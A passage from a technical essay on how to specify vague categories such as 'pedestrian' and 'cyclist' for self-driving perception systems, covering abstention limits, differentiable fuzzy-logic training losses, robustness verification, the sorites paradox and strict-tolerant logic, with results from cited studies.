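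A requirement has to state what the vehicle does while the classifier abstains, and limit how often and for how long it abstains. Limiting the number of abstentions in a moving window prevents both long stretches of abstention and short ones repeated in quick succession. A limit on the overall rate alone would allow long stretches, since two percent of an hour is 72 seconds, which could all fall together. A limit of five successive frames alone would let the classifier abstain for five frames, answer for one and abstain again.

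With figures chosen for illustration, such a requirement could read as follows:

*In each listed condition (dry daylight, night, rain), fewer than 1% of 60-second drives break any of the rules below. The test uses 299 independent recordings per condition, at ten frames per second. Published labels mark every object in the vehicle's path and within 40 m as "pedestrian", "not a pedestrian" or "borderline". In each frame the system outputs "pedestrian", "no pedestrian" or "abstain" for each of these objects. An object without an output counts as "no pedestrian".*

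1. *The system abstains on the same object in at most 5 of any 20 successive frames, and abstains on any object at all in at most 12 frames of the recording.*
2. *While the system abstains, the vehicle slows down by at least 2 m/s every second until it stops.*
3. *For an object labelled "pedestrian", the system outputs "no pedestrian" in at most 2 of any 20 successive frames.*
4. *The system outputs "pedestrian" for objects labelled "not a pedestrian" in at most 12 frames of the recording.*
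5. *For an object labelled "borderline", either answer is acceptable, but rules 1 and 2 still apply.*

*The system passes in a condition if no recording breaks a rule, and fails if seven or more do. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.*

Rules 1 and 3 together ensure that a clear pedestrian gets the right label in at least 13 of any 20 frames. Rule 4 excludes a system that always outputs "pedestrian", which would satisfy the other rules. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 7 m during five frames of abstention, so the team should check that figure against the vehicle's braking distance.

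The number 299 comes from the same calculation as Patel and Jung's minimum. If 1% or more of all drives broke a rule, the chance of finding no violations in 299 recordings would be below 5%. If 1% or fewer did, the chance of finding seven or more violations would be about 3%. The recordings must be independent, so several clips from one drive don't count separately.

Under rule 5, annotators decide which objects are borderline, regardless of when the system abstains. A system therefore passes whether it labels everyone getting on a bicycle "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". If the team wants the vehicle to brake for these people, it has to change their annotation from borderline to "pedestrian", because no limit on abstention will produce that result.

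## Training networks with fuzzy logical constraints

The requirement at the end of the last section tests a classifier after training. A team can also use a rule during training by making it part of the loss, the number that training reduces. The rule then needs a degree of truth, because a verdict of true or false usually stays the same when the network's parameters change slightly, so it doesn't indicate how to adjust them. Researchers call a method for translating rules into losses a differentiable logic, and many such logics use the fuzzy operators described earlier.

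### From a rule to a loss

Take the rule "every cyclist rides a bicycle" and a network that gives each person in an image two scores from 0 to 1, one for "cyclist" and one for "rides a bicycle". The method that van Krieken and colleagues analyse works as follows:

1. Run the network on a batch of images and treat each score as the degree of truth of a basic statement.
2. For each person, compute the degree of "if this is a cyclist, this person rides a bicycle" with a fuzzy conditional.
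3. Combine the results for all the people into one degree for the whole rule.
4. Multiply this degree by a weight and subtract it from the ordinary loss on labelled images.
5. Adjust the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total, and return to step 1.

The first three steps need no labels, so a rule can extract some information from unlabelled images. Logic Tensor Networks, which Luciano Serafini and Artur d'Avila Garcez presented in 2016, work this way, and later projects used them to label objects in images and the relations between those objects. In *Comparing Differentiable Logics for Learning Systems*, Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan (2023) found the weight in step 4 difficult to tune, although it strongly affects the results.

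### How one rule changes two scores

Suppose a network gives a person a score of 0.9 for "cyclist" and 0.2 for "rides a bicycle". The gradient for each score is the rate at which the rule's degree of truth changes as that score rises. Training raises scores with positive gradients and lowers scores with negative gradients.

| Conditional | Degree of the rule | Gradient for "rides a bicycle" | Gradient for "cyclist" |
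|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | 0.3 | 1 | −1 |
| Reichenbach | 0.28 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Product | 0.22 | 1.11 | −0.25 |
| Gödel | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Reichenbach's conditional is "not a, or c" with the product version of "or", which gives 1 − a + a × c, where a and c are the truth values of the rule's first and second parts. Its derivative is a with respect to c and −(1 − c) with respect to a. When a = 0.9 and c = 0.2, these are 0.9 and −0.8, so training raises the network's score for a bicycle ride and, almost as strongly, lowers its score for a cyclist.

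If training could move the two scores directly, in very small steps, a² − (1 − c)² would stay constant, here at 0.17. "Rides a bicycle" would reach 1 when "cyclist" had fallen to √0.17, or about 0.41. The rule would then be fully satisfied, but a detector with a cut-off of 0.5 would no longer report the cyclist. If "rides a bicycle" had started at 0.05, "cyclist" would have fallen to 0 first. In a real network the scores share parameters, so they do not follow this curve exactly. The ordinary loss also pushes "cyclist" back up, but only on labelled images.

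*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (van Krieken, 2024) opens with a parable about training a network with logical constraints. The network reports a white raven in an oak, and its teachers answer "Thou are not a raven" because ravens are black. It then reports a green apple, although oaks don't bear apples, and finally a black raven. By then the loss has halved from 1.6 to 0.8, but something about the raven still seems wrong.

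### The raven paradox

"All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven". A green apple is an instance of the second statement, so it seems to be evidence for the first. This is the raven paradox. Using the rule in a training loss creates a similar problem. If the network classifies an object as a white raven, changing the classification to "black raven" or to "white thing that isn't a raven" raises the rule's degree of truth by the same amount.

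Van Krieken and colleagues point out that the second correction is usually the right one, because there are far more non-black things than ravens. Most objects on a road aren't cyclists either, so lowering "cyclist" would usually be right, but it would be wrong for the real cyclists the network had already detected, whom the safety requirement is meant to protect.

They measured this imbalance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They kept the labels of only 1% of the training images and added rules such as "if both images show a zero, they show the same digit". Without rules, the network's accuracy was 95.2%. The table shows the results of changing only the conditional. The third column gives the share of the total gradient that raised the "then" part, and the last two give the share of the gradient on each part that pointed in the right direction.

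| Conditional | Accuracy | Share on "then" part | "Then" part right | "If" part right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach | 96.3% | 9% | 73% | 98% |
| Łukasiewicz | 96.0% | 50% | 7% | 93% |
| "Not a, or c" with maximum | 95.7% | 8% | 82% | 98% |
| Product | 93.6% | 99% | 0% | 87% |
| Gödel | 90.5% | 100% | 5% | none |

The Gödel conditional can only raise the "then" part, which was nearly always wrong, and the network did worse than with no rules at all. With the Reichenbach conditional, over 90% of the gradient went into lowering the "if" part. A network can learn from this. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) had earlier tested rules that mentioned particular digits only in the "if" part. Such rules can only show what a digit is not, but they raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.6%.

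Much of the gradient from Reichenbach's conditional also comes from cases that need no correction. When both scores are 0, the rule is satisfied, but the gradient for the "if" part is still −1. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore pass the conditional's degree of truth through an S-shaped curve that maps 0 to 0 and 1 to 1. With the steepness they recommend, the curve multiplies the gradient by about 2.3 when the rule is half true and by 0.1 when it is fully true. In the comparison above, this "sigmoidal" conditional matched Reichenbach's at 96.3%. With a simpler training algorithm, it beat Reichenbach's, reaching 97.3%.

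Their best result, 98.0%, came from using two sets of rules together. Ladder Networks, which use unlabelled images but no rules, had already reached 98.9% with 100 labelled images.

### Operators that stop the training signal

A rule about "every cyclist" also needs an operator for "every". One option is the minimum, but it has a nonzero gradient only for the person who satisfies the rule least, who may be a genuine exception. The Łukasiewicz operator has zero gradient unless the average degree of satisfaction across n people is above (n − 1)/n. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this condition holds for only 1/n! of all possible inputs, or one in 3.6 million for ten people.

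The product does better when its logarithm is used instead. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of logarithms, the same form as the cross-entropy loss that classifiers already use, and gives the largest gradients to the people with the lowest degrees. This log-product was the best operator for "every" in the experiment.

According to a theorem by Peter Varnai and Dimos Dimarogonas, no "and" operator has all three of these properties: "A and A" has the same degree as A, the grouping of several parts doesn't matter, and improving either part always improves the whole. The minimum lacks the third property, and the product lacks the first. *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory* (Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) discusses this theorem, checks such properties for six logics with a proof assistant, and corrects errors in the published proofs. *Logic of Differentiable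 Logics* (Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2023) had earlier proposed a common language in which one can write a rule once and translate it into the loss of each logic.

Van Krieken and colleagues had to combine operators from different fuzzy logics to get the highest accuracy. When operators are mixed this way, sentences that are equivalent in classical logic can have different degrees of truth, so two engineers who word the same requirement differently may train different networks.

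### Semantic loss and the meaning of 0.7

Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, treats the same scores as probabilities of independent events. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule is true. For the cyclist, that probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28, the same as Reichenbach's value. Training can therefore also reduce this loss by making the network stop reporting the cyclist.

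The product operators and the exact probability give different values when a statement occurs more than once. Take the rule "exactly one of 'pedestrian' and 'cyclist' applies", with both scores at 0.5. The probability is 0.5. The product operators give 0.75 for "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0.75 for "not both", then multiply these to get 0.56, which treats the two parts as independent. The exact probability takes longer to compute, and the time can grow exponentially with the number of basic statements.

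Neither approach requires the category to be vague. The question of whether an image shows a zero normally has a definite answer, and a score of 0.7 for "zero" is an intermediate value on the way to 0 or 1. The degree is a smooth substitute for a true-or-false rule, used so that gradients can be calculated. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that their classification task is about probability, not vagueness.

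Training with logical rules can conflict with membership degrees. For the half-mounted person with 35 of 50 votes for "pedestrian", a network trained on vote shares should output 0.7 for "pedestrian" and 0.3 for "cyclist", and these are the correct final values. If a rule requires that exactly one of the two words applies, semantic loss assigns the rule a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 and pushes the scores towards 1 and 0. Łukasiewicz's operators allow the vote shares to stay because the two scores add up to 1, which already fully satisfies the rule. A team that trains on votes therefore has to check that its rules don't push borderline cases to one side.

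### When full satisfaction is enough

The finished system usually compares each score with a cut-off, for example 0.5, and the sharp rule is then either true or false. Whether a high degree guarantees that it is true depends on the operators:

- With minimum, maximum and 1 − a, any degree above 0.5 is enough, provided the conditional is "not a, or c".
- With the product operators and Reichenbach's conditional, a degree of exactly 1 is enough, but 0.99 isn't. If ten boxes each have a score of 0.4 for "pedestrian", "at least one box contains a pedestrian" has a degree of 0.994, although no box reaches the cut-off.
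- With Łukasiewicz's operators, even a degree of 1 may not be enough. Suppose "cyclist" and "in the path" both have 0.6 and "brake" has 0.2. "Cyclist and in the path" has degree 0.2, so "if there is a cyclist in the path, brake" has degree 1. At a cut-off of 0.5, there is a cyclist in the path and the vehicle doesn't brake.

The differentiable logic DL2 (Marc Fischer and colleagues, 2019) turns each comparison directly into a loss. "x is at most y" has a loss of x − y, or 0 if that is negative. "And" adds losses and "or" multiplies them. The loss is 0 exactly when the sharp rule is true. In *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026), Capucci, Atkey and colleagues consider this guarantee of little use because the loss is never exactly 0 in practice. A small loss is also hard to interpret. If both halves of an "or" miss their limits by 0.1, the loss is only 0.01, the same as for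 a single comparison that misses by 0.01.

### From a low loss to a verified network

The degree in step 3 also covers only the images in the batch, so a team needs a separate test to find out whether a trained network obeys a rule on other images. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues compared seven differentiable logics in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026) by training small networks with each logic and then verifying the networks.

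One of their tasks resembles the choice between "pedestrian" and "cyclist". A network has to name the three visible faces of a die, and the rule is that exactly one face of each opposite pair is visible. The rule must hold for the photograph and for every image that differs from it only slightly. They tested this in two ways. An attack follows the gradient of a loss to look for a nearby image that breaks the rule. The verifier Marabou instead tries to prove that no such image exists. The table gives the average percentage of test photographs over five training runs:

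| Trained with | No violation found, own loss | No violation found, QLL loss | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | 25.6 | 6.2 |
| Gödel | 85.8 | 24.5 | 2.9 |
| Łukasiewicz | 92.2 | 27.0 | 5.9 |
| Product | 92.2 | 30.9 | 3.4 |
| DL2 | 90.0 | 34.1 | 3.2 |
| QLL | 51.5 | 49.7 | 14.7 |

QLL (Quantitative Linear Logic) is the paper's own proposal. Judged by their own losses, the fuzzy logics and DL2 look far better than QLL, but Marabou could verify the networks trained with them no more often than a network trained without the rule. The task had only 68 test photographs and results varied widely between runs, so the small differences in the last column mean little. The gap between the first and last columns is too large to be explained by the small test set and the variation between runs. On a robustness task with MNIST digits, the figures for Gödel logic were 94.7% under its own attack,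 0.3% under the QLL attack and 0% verified.

Flinkow and colleagues think flat gradients contribute to the gap. In DL2 and the fuzzy logics, the gradient vanishes once the rule holds. An attack that starts from an image where the rule holds has no direction to follow, so its failure to find a violation is weak evidence that none exists.

QLL uses scores from minus to plus infinity, where 0 or less counts as true, and smooth versions of maximum and minimum whose gradients never vanish. On the MNIST task, Marabou verified 46% of the cases for QLL and 10.4% for DL2. Accuracy without any attack was 96.1% for QLL and 97.1% for DL2. The 46% figure had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, and Marabou had not decided another 30% of the QLL cases after 30 seconds.

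A QLL loss below 0 doesn't prove that the sharp rule holds. If both halves of an "or" miss by 0.1, the smooth minimum at the setting used in these tests is about −0.04, which counts as true. A loss below 0 guarantees the sharp rule only when the loss uses the exact maximum and minimum, and Flinkow and colleagues have no proven bound that links the training loss to the sharp rule. They also describe their experiments as purely demonstrative. Even with images only 28 pixels wide, verification took almost nine days of computing, and training took less than four.

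Capucci and colleagues would instead change the standard by defining a degree of satisfaction that corresponds exactly to the loss. They find it unreasonable that two nearly identical networks can get opposite verdicts because one lies just beyond a limit. Under their definition, the loss measures how well a network satisfies a constraint, but a team that has to approve or reject the network still needs a threshold for passing.

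Marabou checks sharp comparisons, such as whether an image's true class has the highest score, but the half-mounted person has no true class. Another rule that Flinkow and colleagues tested could be adapted to this case. They divided pictures of clothing and footwear into two groups and allowed the network to confuse a shirt with a coat, but not with a sandal. With QLL, Marabou verified this rule for 87% of the test images. A team could put "pedestrian" and "cyclist" in one group and require that, for the half-mounted person, the higher of those two scores exceed the score of every class outside the group. Marabou could then check the rule without anyone deciding which of the two words applies.

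## Robustness requirements and the sorites paradox

The dice test in the last section required a rule to hold for a photograph and for every image that differed from it only slightly. The most common requirement of this form is local robustness, which requires only that the label stay the same. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a classifier F as locally robust at an input x with radius ε if F(x′) = F(x) for every input x′ whose distance from x is at most ε.

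For images, the distance is often the largest change in any pixel value. A colour image stores each pixel as three values from 0 to 255. A common radius for small colour images is 8/255 of the full scale, so each value can rise or fall by up to 8.

People can hardly see a brightness change of at most 8 levels, so a specification writer may want to require local robustness at every input. Such a change would then never affect whether an input is labelled "pedestrian". This is the tolerance principle, applied to brightness levels instead of millimetres of debris.

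### Thirty-two steps from any image to any other

Take a photograph x of a pedestrian and a photograph y of the same road with nobody on it. Blend them in 32 equal steps, so that image k is x + (k/32)(y − x). No number changes by more than 255/32, or about 7.97, from one image to the next, so neighbouring images are always within the limit, even after rounding to whole numbers. (Thirty-one steps of 8 would cover only 248 levels, which is not enough to get from black to white.)

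If the classifier is robust at every image, images 0 and 1 have the same label, so do images 1 and 2, and so on up to image 32. The empty road therefore gets the label "pedestrian". Since x and y could have been any two images, the classifier gives every image the same label, here "pedestrian", and a vehicle using it would brake constantly.

A more general proof works even if the radius varies from input to input. Suppose every input has some radius, however small, within which the label stays the same. The set of inputs labelled "pedestrian" then contains a small ball around each of its members, and so does the set of all other inputs. By definition, a connected space cannot be divided into two non-empty sets of this kind, so if the input space is connected, one of the sets must be empty. The same holds for every label, so a classifier that is robust at every point of a connected input space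 gives every input the same label.

The image halfway through the blend shows a half-transparent person, which no camera will record. But when the same method blends two successive frames of someone getting onto a bicycle, the images in between look almost like the frames themselves.

### Supervenience, tolerance and connectedness

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Classificatory Sorites, Probabilistic Supervenience, and Rule-Making*, treat the sorites as a problem about any system that responds to stimuli, whether a person or a machine. They show that three conditions cannot hold together:

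- *Supervenience*: the system always gives the same response to the same stimulus.
- *Tolerance*: every stimulus has a vicinity, a set of stimuli close to it, in which the response is constant.
- *Connectedness*: there are two stimuli with different responses that overlapping vicinities link in a finite chain, whichever vicinity one picks for each stimulus.

Dzhafarov (2016) shows in *A Note on the Reverse Mathematics of the Sorites* that if two connected stimuli get different responses, some stimulus has no vicinity in which the response is constant. An ordinary trained network gives the same output for the same image, and any two images are connected, so tolerance is the condition that fails. Some image lies so close to a boundary that the network's output changes within any radius around it, however small.

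People do not always answer consistently, so Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov treat the probability of each answer as the response. The share of annotators who call someone a pedestrian can fall from 0.70 to 0.69 between two neighbouring images without seeming odd. The difficulty returns when a team sets a quota that turns the shares into labels.

Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov also reject the epistemicist claim that the boundary is unknowable. If a system responds consistently, a tester can find its boundary to any precision by repeated halving. In the 32-step blend, a tester who knows that the two ends have different labels needs five more queries to find two neighbouring images with different labels. Dzhafarov and Dzhafarov consider the position of the boundary arbitrary for people who make rules, but argue that this poses no problem for classical logic.

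Dean and Sanders (2025), in *From Real Analysis to the Sorites Paradox via Reverse Mathematics*, examine versions of the paradox without a fixed step. In the *continuous sorites*, the tolerance principle is that whatever holds up to a limit also holds at the limit. A contradiction follows only if every bounded set of real numbers has a least upper bound. Their *covering sorites* gives every point a neighbourhood in which the predicate does not change, like a robustness radius that varies from image to image. Deriving the contradiction here requires the Heine–Borel theorem, by which finitely many of these neighbourhoods are enough to cover the whole interval.

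Both mathematical assumptions are non-constructive, meaning they assert that things exist without giving a method for computing them. Someone who accepts only computable objects can therefore resist these two arguments. An engineer who demands a fixed radius of 8/255 cannot object on these grounds, because the chain has 32 steps and consists of whole numbers.

### Robustness at chosen inputs

A team usually demands robustness only at listed inputs, such as the photographs in a test set. *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* (Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues, 2023) explains that every network has regions where its prediction flips, and that ideally these contain only nonsensical inputs that no person would assign to a class. Random noise is nonsensical in this sense, but a sharp photograph of someone with one leg over a bicycle is not.

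Two inputs with different labels can both be robust with radius ε only if they are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the image halfway between them would need both labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real datasets leave enough room. The distances are the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Usual radius | Closest training images of different classes | Closest test and training images of different classes |
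|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All these distances are more than twice the usual radius once a few very noisy images and some duplicates with conflicting labels are removed. In SVHN, these were 3 of the 73,257 training images.

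Yang and colleagues also prove that if the classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is fully accurate and robust with radius r at every example. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member. An example changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same.

The distances are weak evidence of whether a dataset contains borderline cases. A distance of 0.212 means that at least one pixel value differs by 54 levels, which can happen when an outline moves by a single pixel. Yang and colleagues suggest that some dogs may look like cats, but that such images are mostly missing from standard datasets because these are "quite clean".

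A driving recording is not cleaned in this way. Suppose someone stands still astride a bicycle, and the annotator changes the label from "pedestrian" to "cyclist" between two frames that differ by at most 16 levels in any pixel value. No classifier can then match both labels and be robust within radius 8/255 of both frames.

The score also depends on which inputs the team lists. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, warn that a classifier could be robust on 70% of one test set and only 40% of another from the same source. They propose also requiring that the label stay the same under small changes to every input near a test input. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, replace the list with a program that generates random "meaningful" inputs for each class. Ideally, these inputs are far from the true class boundaries,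 so whoever writes the program has to leave out the borderline cases.

### A radius that is too large

A robust classifier can also make the opposite error of ignoring a change that matters. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call this excessive invariance in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). In one of their examples, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 for human readers, but an excessively invariant model still outputs "3".

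They tested a model with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the MNIST test images, it provably gives the correct label even if every pixel changes by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tramèr and colleagues then changed test images within this limit, by hand or with a program that moved each image towards a similar one of another class. Forty people labelled the results. The changes succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw an image agreed on a new label:

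| Largest change per pixel | New label, changed by program | New label, changed by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

On the 100 images that the program had changed by up to 0.4, the guaranteed model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the people on only 63%. On the 50 images changed by hand, it agreed with them on 12%. The proof behind the guarantee is correct, but it was a mistake to assume that a change of 0.4 never turns one digit into another.

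These results also limit what one can conclude from the distances between classes. The closest MNIST training images from different classes are 0.737 apart, so by Yang and colleagues' proof a classifier can be perfectly accurate and robust within a radius of about 0.37. But people saw a different digit in about a fifth of the images that the program changed by 0.3. The gap between classes is wide because the dataset lacks the images in between, many of which people can read.

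Tramèr and colleagues cite similar findings for photographs. A change of 32/255, only four steps of 8/255, can turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Other changes of the same size are meaningless noise, so no single radius separates the changes that matter from those that don't. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always separates the two is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

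Adding slightly rotated and shifted digits to the training data made models agree with people somewhat more often, but those with a large radius still did worse than a model with no robustness training.

### How much frost people tolerate

One way to choose a limit is to measure how much change people can tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) measured this with about 2,000 participants and eight kinds of image change, including frost, blur, brightness and random noise. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds and answered "car" or "not car". The experiment used 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each kind of change, and five people labelled each image.

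They measured visual change on a scale from 0 to 1, using a formula designed to match human judgements of image quality. A change that nobody can see, or that improves the image, counts as 0. For frost, the experiment led to two requirements:

- *Correctness*: the system's accuracy must not drop for images with a visual change of up to 0.84.
- *Consistency*: the share of images that keep their label must not drop for a visual change of up to 0.91. The comparison is with images that have hardly changed, so this test needs no correct labels.

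To find these limits, Hu and colleagues sorted the image pairs by visual change and divided them into intervals. They set the limit where people's performance falls significantly below its starting level, according to a one-sided binomial test at the 5% level.

The cut-off therefore depends partly on how many answers the researchers collect. Suppose people are right about 95% of the original images. With 100 answers in an interval, the test detects a drop only if they get 90% or fewer right. With 1,000, about 94% is low enough. A larger experiment can produce a stricter limit on frost even though people see just as well as before.

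The limits also depend on the images. On the small, blurry photographs of CIFAR-10, both frost limits were 0.61, so a team would have to repeat the experiment for a camera with a different resolution. Random 60% subsets of the larger ImageNet photographs gave much the same curves as the full set.

None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but this does not mean that all of them were worse than required. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet50's accuracy dropped by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.61. A pass requires the drop plus 1.645 standard deviations to be at most zero, but the sum was 1.45 points. With the same standard deviation, ResNet50 would have passed only if it had been a full percentage point more accurate on noisy images than on clean ones. Subtracting 1.645 standard deviations from the drop instead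 gives −0.55 points, so the data do not show at this confidence level that accuracy dropped at all. If the possible results were pass, fail and inconclusive, this one would be inconclusive.

The frost requirements do not give rise to a sorites argument. They limit the change from an original photograph, so a frosted image is never the starting point for adding more frost. They also concern averages, and allow the labels of individual images to change as long as overall accuracy stays the same. But the participants had only two answers to choose from, so the experiment cannot show how much frost makes a car a borderline case.

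### Robustness above a confidence level

A team can also write a requirement that covers all inputs except those the network classifies with low confidence. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines a network's confidence in a class as the score for that class minus the highest score for any other. A network is globally robust at level δ if no permitted change alters the label of any input the network classifies with confidence of at least δ.

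This blocks the chain of 32 steps. An image with confidence δ or more has neighbours with the same label, but their confidence may be lower than δ, in which case the requirement does not cover the neighbours of those images. For debris, the corresponding principle would be "if a block is clearly an obstacle, a block 1 mm lower is an obstacle". Accepting this principle does not commit one to braking for cardboard.

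Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's program looks for the smallest δ at which a network is robust. It treats the search as an optimization problem and tightens upper and lower bounds on δ. After at most three hours per problem, the average gap between the bounds was 1.9, compared with 154.7 for Marabou. In one MNIST example, the program found the exact δ above which blackening a 3 × 3 square in the centre never turns a "2" into a "3".

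Like a raw detector score, δ has no fixed meaning outside the network, because doubling all the output scores doubles δ without changing any label. A network may also classify the half-mounted person with very high confidence, and the requirement then applies to this person as it does to a clear pedestrian. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's definition has a variant that forbids only certain changes of label, so a team could treat "pedestrian" and "cyclist" as one group here too.

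### An extra class for "too close to call"

Leino and colleagues add a class, written ⊥, for inputs that are too close to a boundary. Their version of global robustness requires any two inputs within distance ε of each other to have the same label, unless at least one gets ⊥. The chain from pedestrian to cyclist can then change labels only by passing through ⊥.

They build such a network as follows:

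1. For each class i, compute a number K_i that limits how much the class's score can change per unit of distance in the input.
2. For a given input, find the class j with the highest score.
3. For every other class i, add (K_i + K_j) × ε to its score. This allows for the worst case, in which class i gains and class j loses as much as possible within distance ε.
4. If the largest of these sums exceeds the score of class j, output ⊥. Otherwise output j.

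Let K be 4 for both "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and let ε be 0.2, so that the allowance is 1.6. If the pedestrian score is 5 and the cyclist score is 3, the cyclist score plus the allowance is 4.6, which is below 5, so the output is "pedestrian". If the scores are 4.5 and 3.2, the sum is 4.8, which is above 4.5, so the output is ⊥. Any label other than ⊥ comes with a proof that the original network is locally robust at that input with radius ε. Using ε/2 in step 3 is enough to keep different labels at least ε apart everywhere.

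The results from 2021 show how much this cost. The distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance over all pixel values:

| Dataset | Radius | Correct without the test for ⊥ | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0% | 95.7% |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5% | 22.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network thus had the right answer for a further 18.6% of the images but returned ⊥. Few of these can be borderline cases in the ordinary sense, since most CIFAR-10 images clearly show an animal or a vehicle. Training also discourages the use of ⊥ for borderline cases, because it treats ⊥ as a wrong answer for every training image. If a training image shows a half-mounted person labelled "pedestrian", the network learns to move the ⊥ region away from that image.

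Calzavara and colleagues point out that one can convert any existing classifier in a similar way, by returning ⊥ wherever an analysis cannot prove that the classifier's label is stable. Like the classifiers with a reject option, the converted classifier may abstain on a clear case of a pedestrian.

The extra class, ⊥, still has sharp boundaries. In the example above, the network outputs "pedestrian" when that score leads by 1.61 and ⊥ when it leads by 1.59. If ⊥ counts as an ordinary label, the constancy proof applies again, and a network that uses more than one label cannot be robust everywhere. Leino and colleagues' definition avoids this result only because it permits any change to or from ⊥.

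### Tolerance without chaining

Each of these proposals restricts the tolerance principle. Cobreros, Égré and colleagues instead keep the principle and restrict how people may reason with it. Their strict–tolerant logic, from *Tolerant, classical, strict* (2012), starts with a sharp boundary and a similarity relation, then defines two further kinds of truth. An object is *strictly* P if everything similar to it is P, and *tolerantly* P if at least one thing similar to it is P.

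Suppose the cut-off for "obstacle" is 100 mm, all heights are whole millimetres, and blocks are similar if they differ by at most 1 mm:

| Height | Strictly an obstacle | Obstacle by the cut-off | Tolerantly an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 mm | yes | yes | yes |
| 100 mm | no | yes | yes |
| 99 mm | no | no | yes |
| 98 mm | no | no | no |

An argument is valid in this logic if its conclusion is tolerantly true whenever its premises are strictly true. "This block is an obstacle, and that one is similar, so that one is an obstacle" is valid, because anything similar to a strict obstacle is tolerantly an obstacle. But the conclusion is only tolerantly true, so it can't be used as a premise for the next step. One can infer from the 101 mm block that the 100 mm block is an obstacle, but can't repeat the inference for smaller blocks.

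Cobreros and colleagues, in *Vagueness, truth and permissive consequence*, describe such reasoning as moving from premises that meet one standard to a conclusion that meets a weaker one. The logic loses little apart from the chaining of inferences. It accepts the same arguments as classical logic, according to an abstract in PhilArchive's *Results for 'strict-tolerant logics'*. *Effects of the Strict-Tolerant Approach on Intuitionistic and Minimal Logic* (2025) extends the approach to logics weaker than classical logic.

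The 100 mm block is also tolerantly *not* an obstacle, because the 99 mm block is similar to it. So "It is an obstacle and it isn't" is tolerantly true, which fits the high ratings many of Ripley's students gave such sentences.

If "similar" means "within distance ε", it is strictly true for a classifier that an image shows a pedestrian exactly when the classifier labels it "pedestrian" and is locally robust there. A robustness verifier proves both conditions. The proof guarantees the label "pedestrian" for every image within ε of the verified one, but not that the classifier is robust at those images. A safety case that goes from a verified photograph to a similar image, and then to images similar to that one, repeats the sorites argument and needs a new proof at each step.

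The logic therefore gives a specification a rule for how far one verified result can be extended, but it does not set a boundary for "obstacle", because strict and tolerant truth both depend on the 100 mm that somebody chose at the start.

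## Whether the sharp boundary disappears or moves

Philosophers have long objected that treatments of vagueness tend to keep a sharp boundary and only put it in a new place. For "obstacle", the objection runs as follows:

- *A third value* replaces one line with two. A 150 mm block is an obstacle and a 149 mm block is borderline, while a 50 mm block is borderline and a 49 mm block is not an obstacle.
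- *A membership curve* gives an 87 mm block degree 0.37, and nobody could defend that figure against 0.35.
- *A set of precisifications* has an edge of its own, because a cut-off of 150 mm is admissible and one of 151 mm is not.

The objection to a plain cut-off at 100 mm was that one millimetre shouldn't decide whether a block is an obstacle. The same objection applies to a borderline range, because one millimetre still decides whether a block is borderline. The limits of 5 and 15 cm were only illustrations, and published ranges are hardly more settled. Ciucci and colleagues give the borderline heights for "tall" as 1.70 to 1.80 m in one paragraph and 1.60 to 1.80 m in the next, and call the range "questionably overprecise".

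### Borderline cases of "borderline"

Higher-order vagueness is vagueness about where the borderline region begins and ends. *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness* (Wright, 2010) quotes two classic statements of it. Michael Dummett imagined a new word, "eminence", for things that are neither definitely hills nor definitely mountains, and observed that some things would then be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences. Bertrand Russell considered a ban on using a word anywhere in its unclear region, and answered that nobody can define that region accurately. In annotation, a class "getting on a bicycle" between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" would be like Dummett's "eminence", and an ignore label works like Russell's ban.

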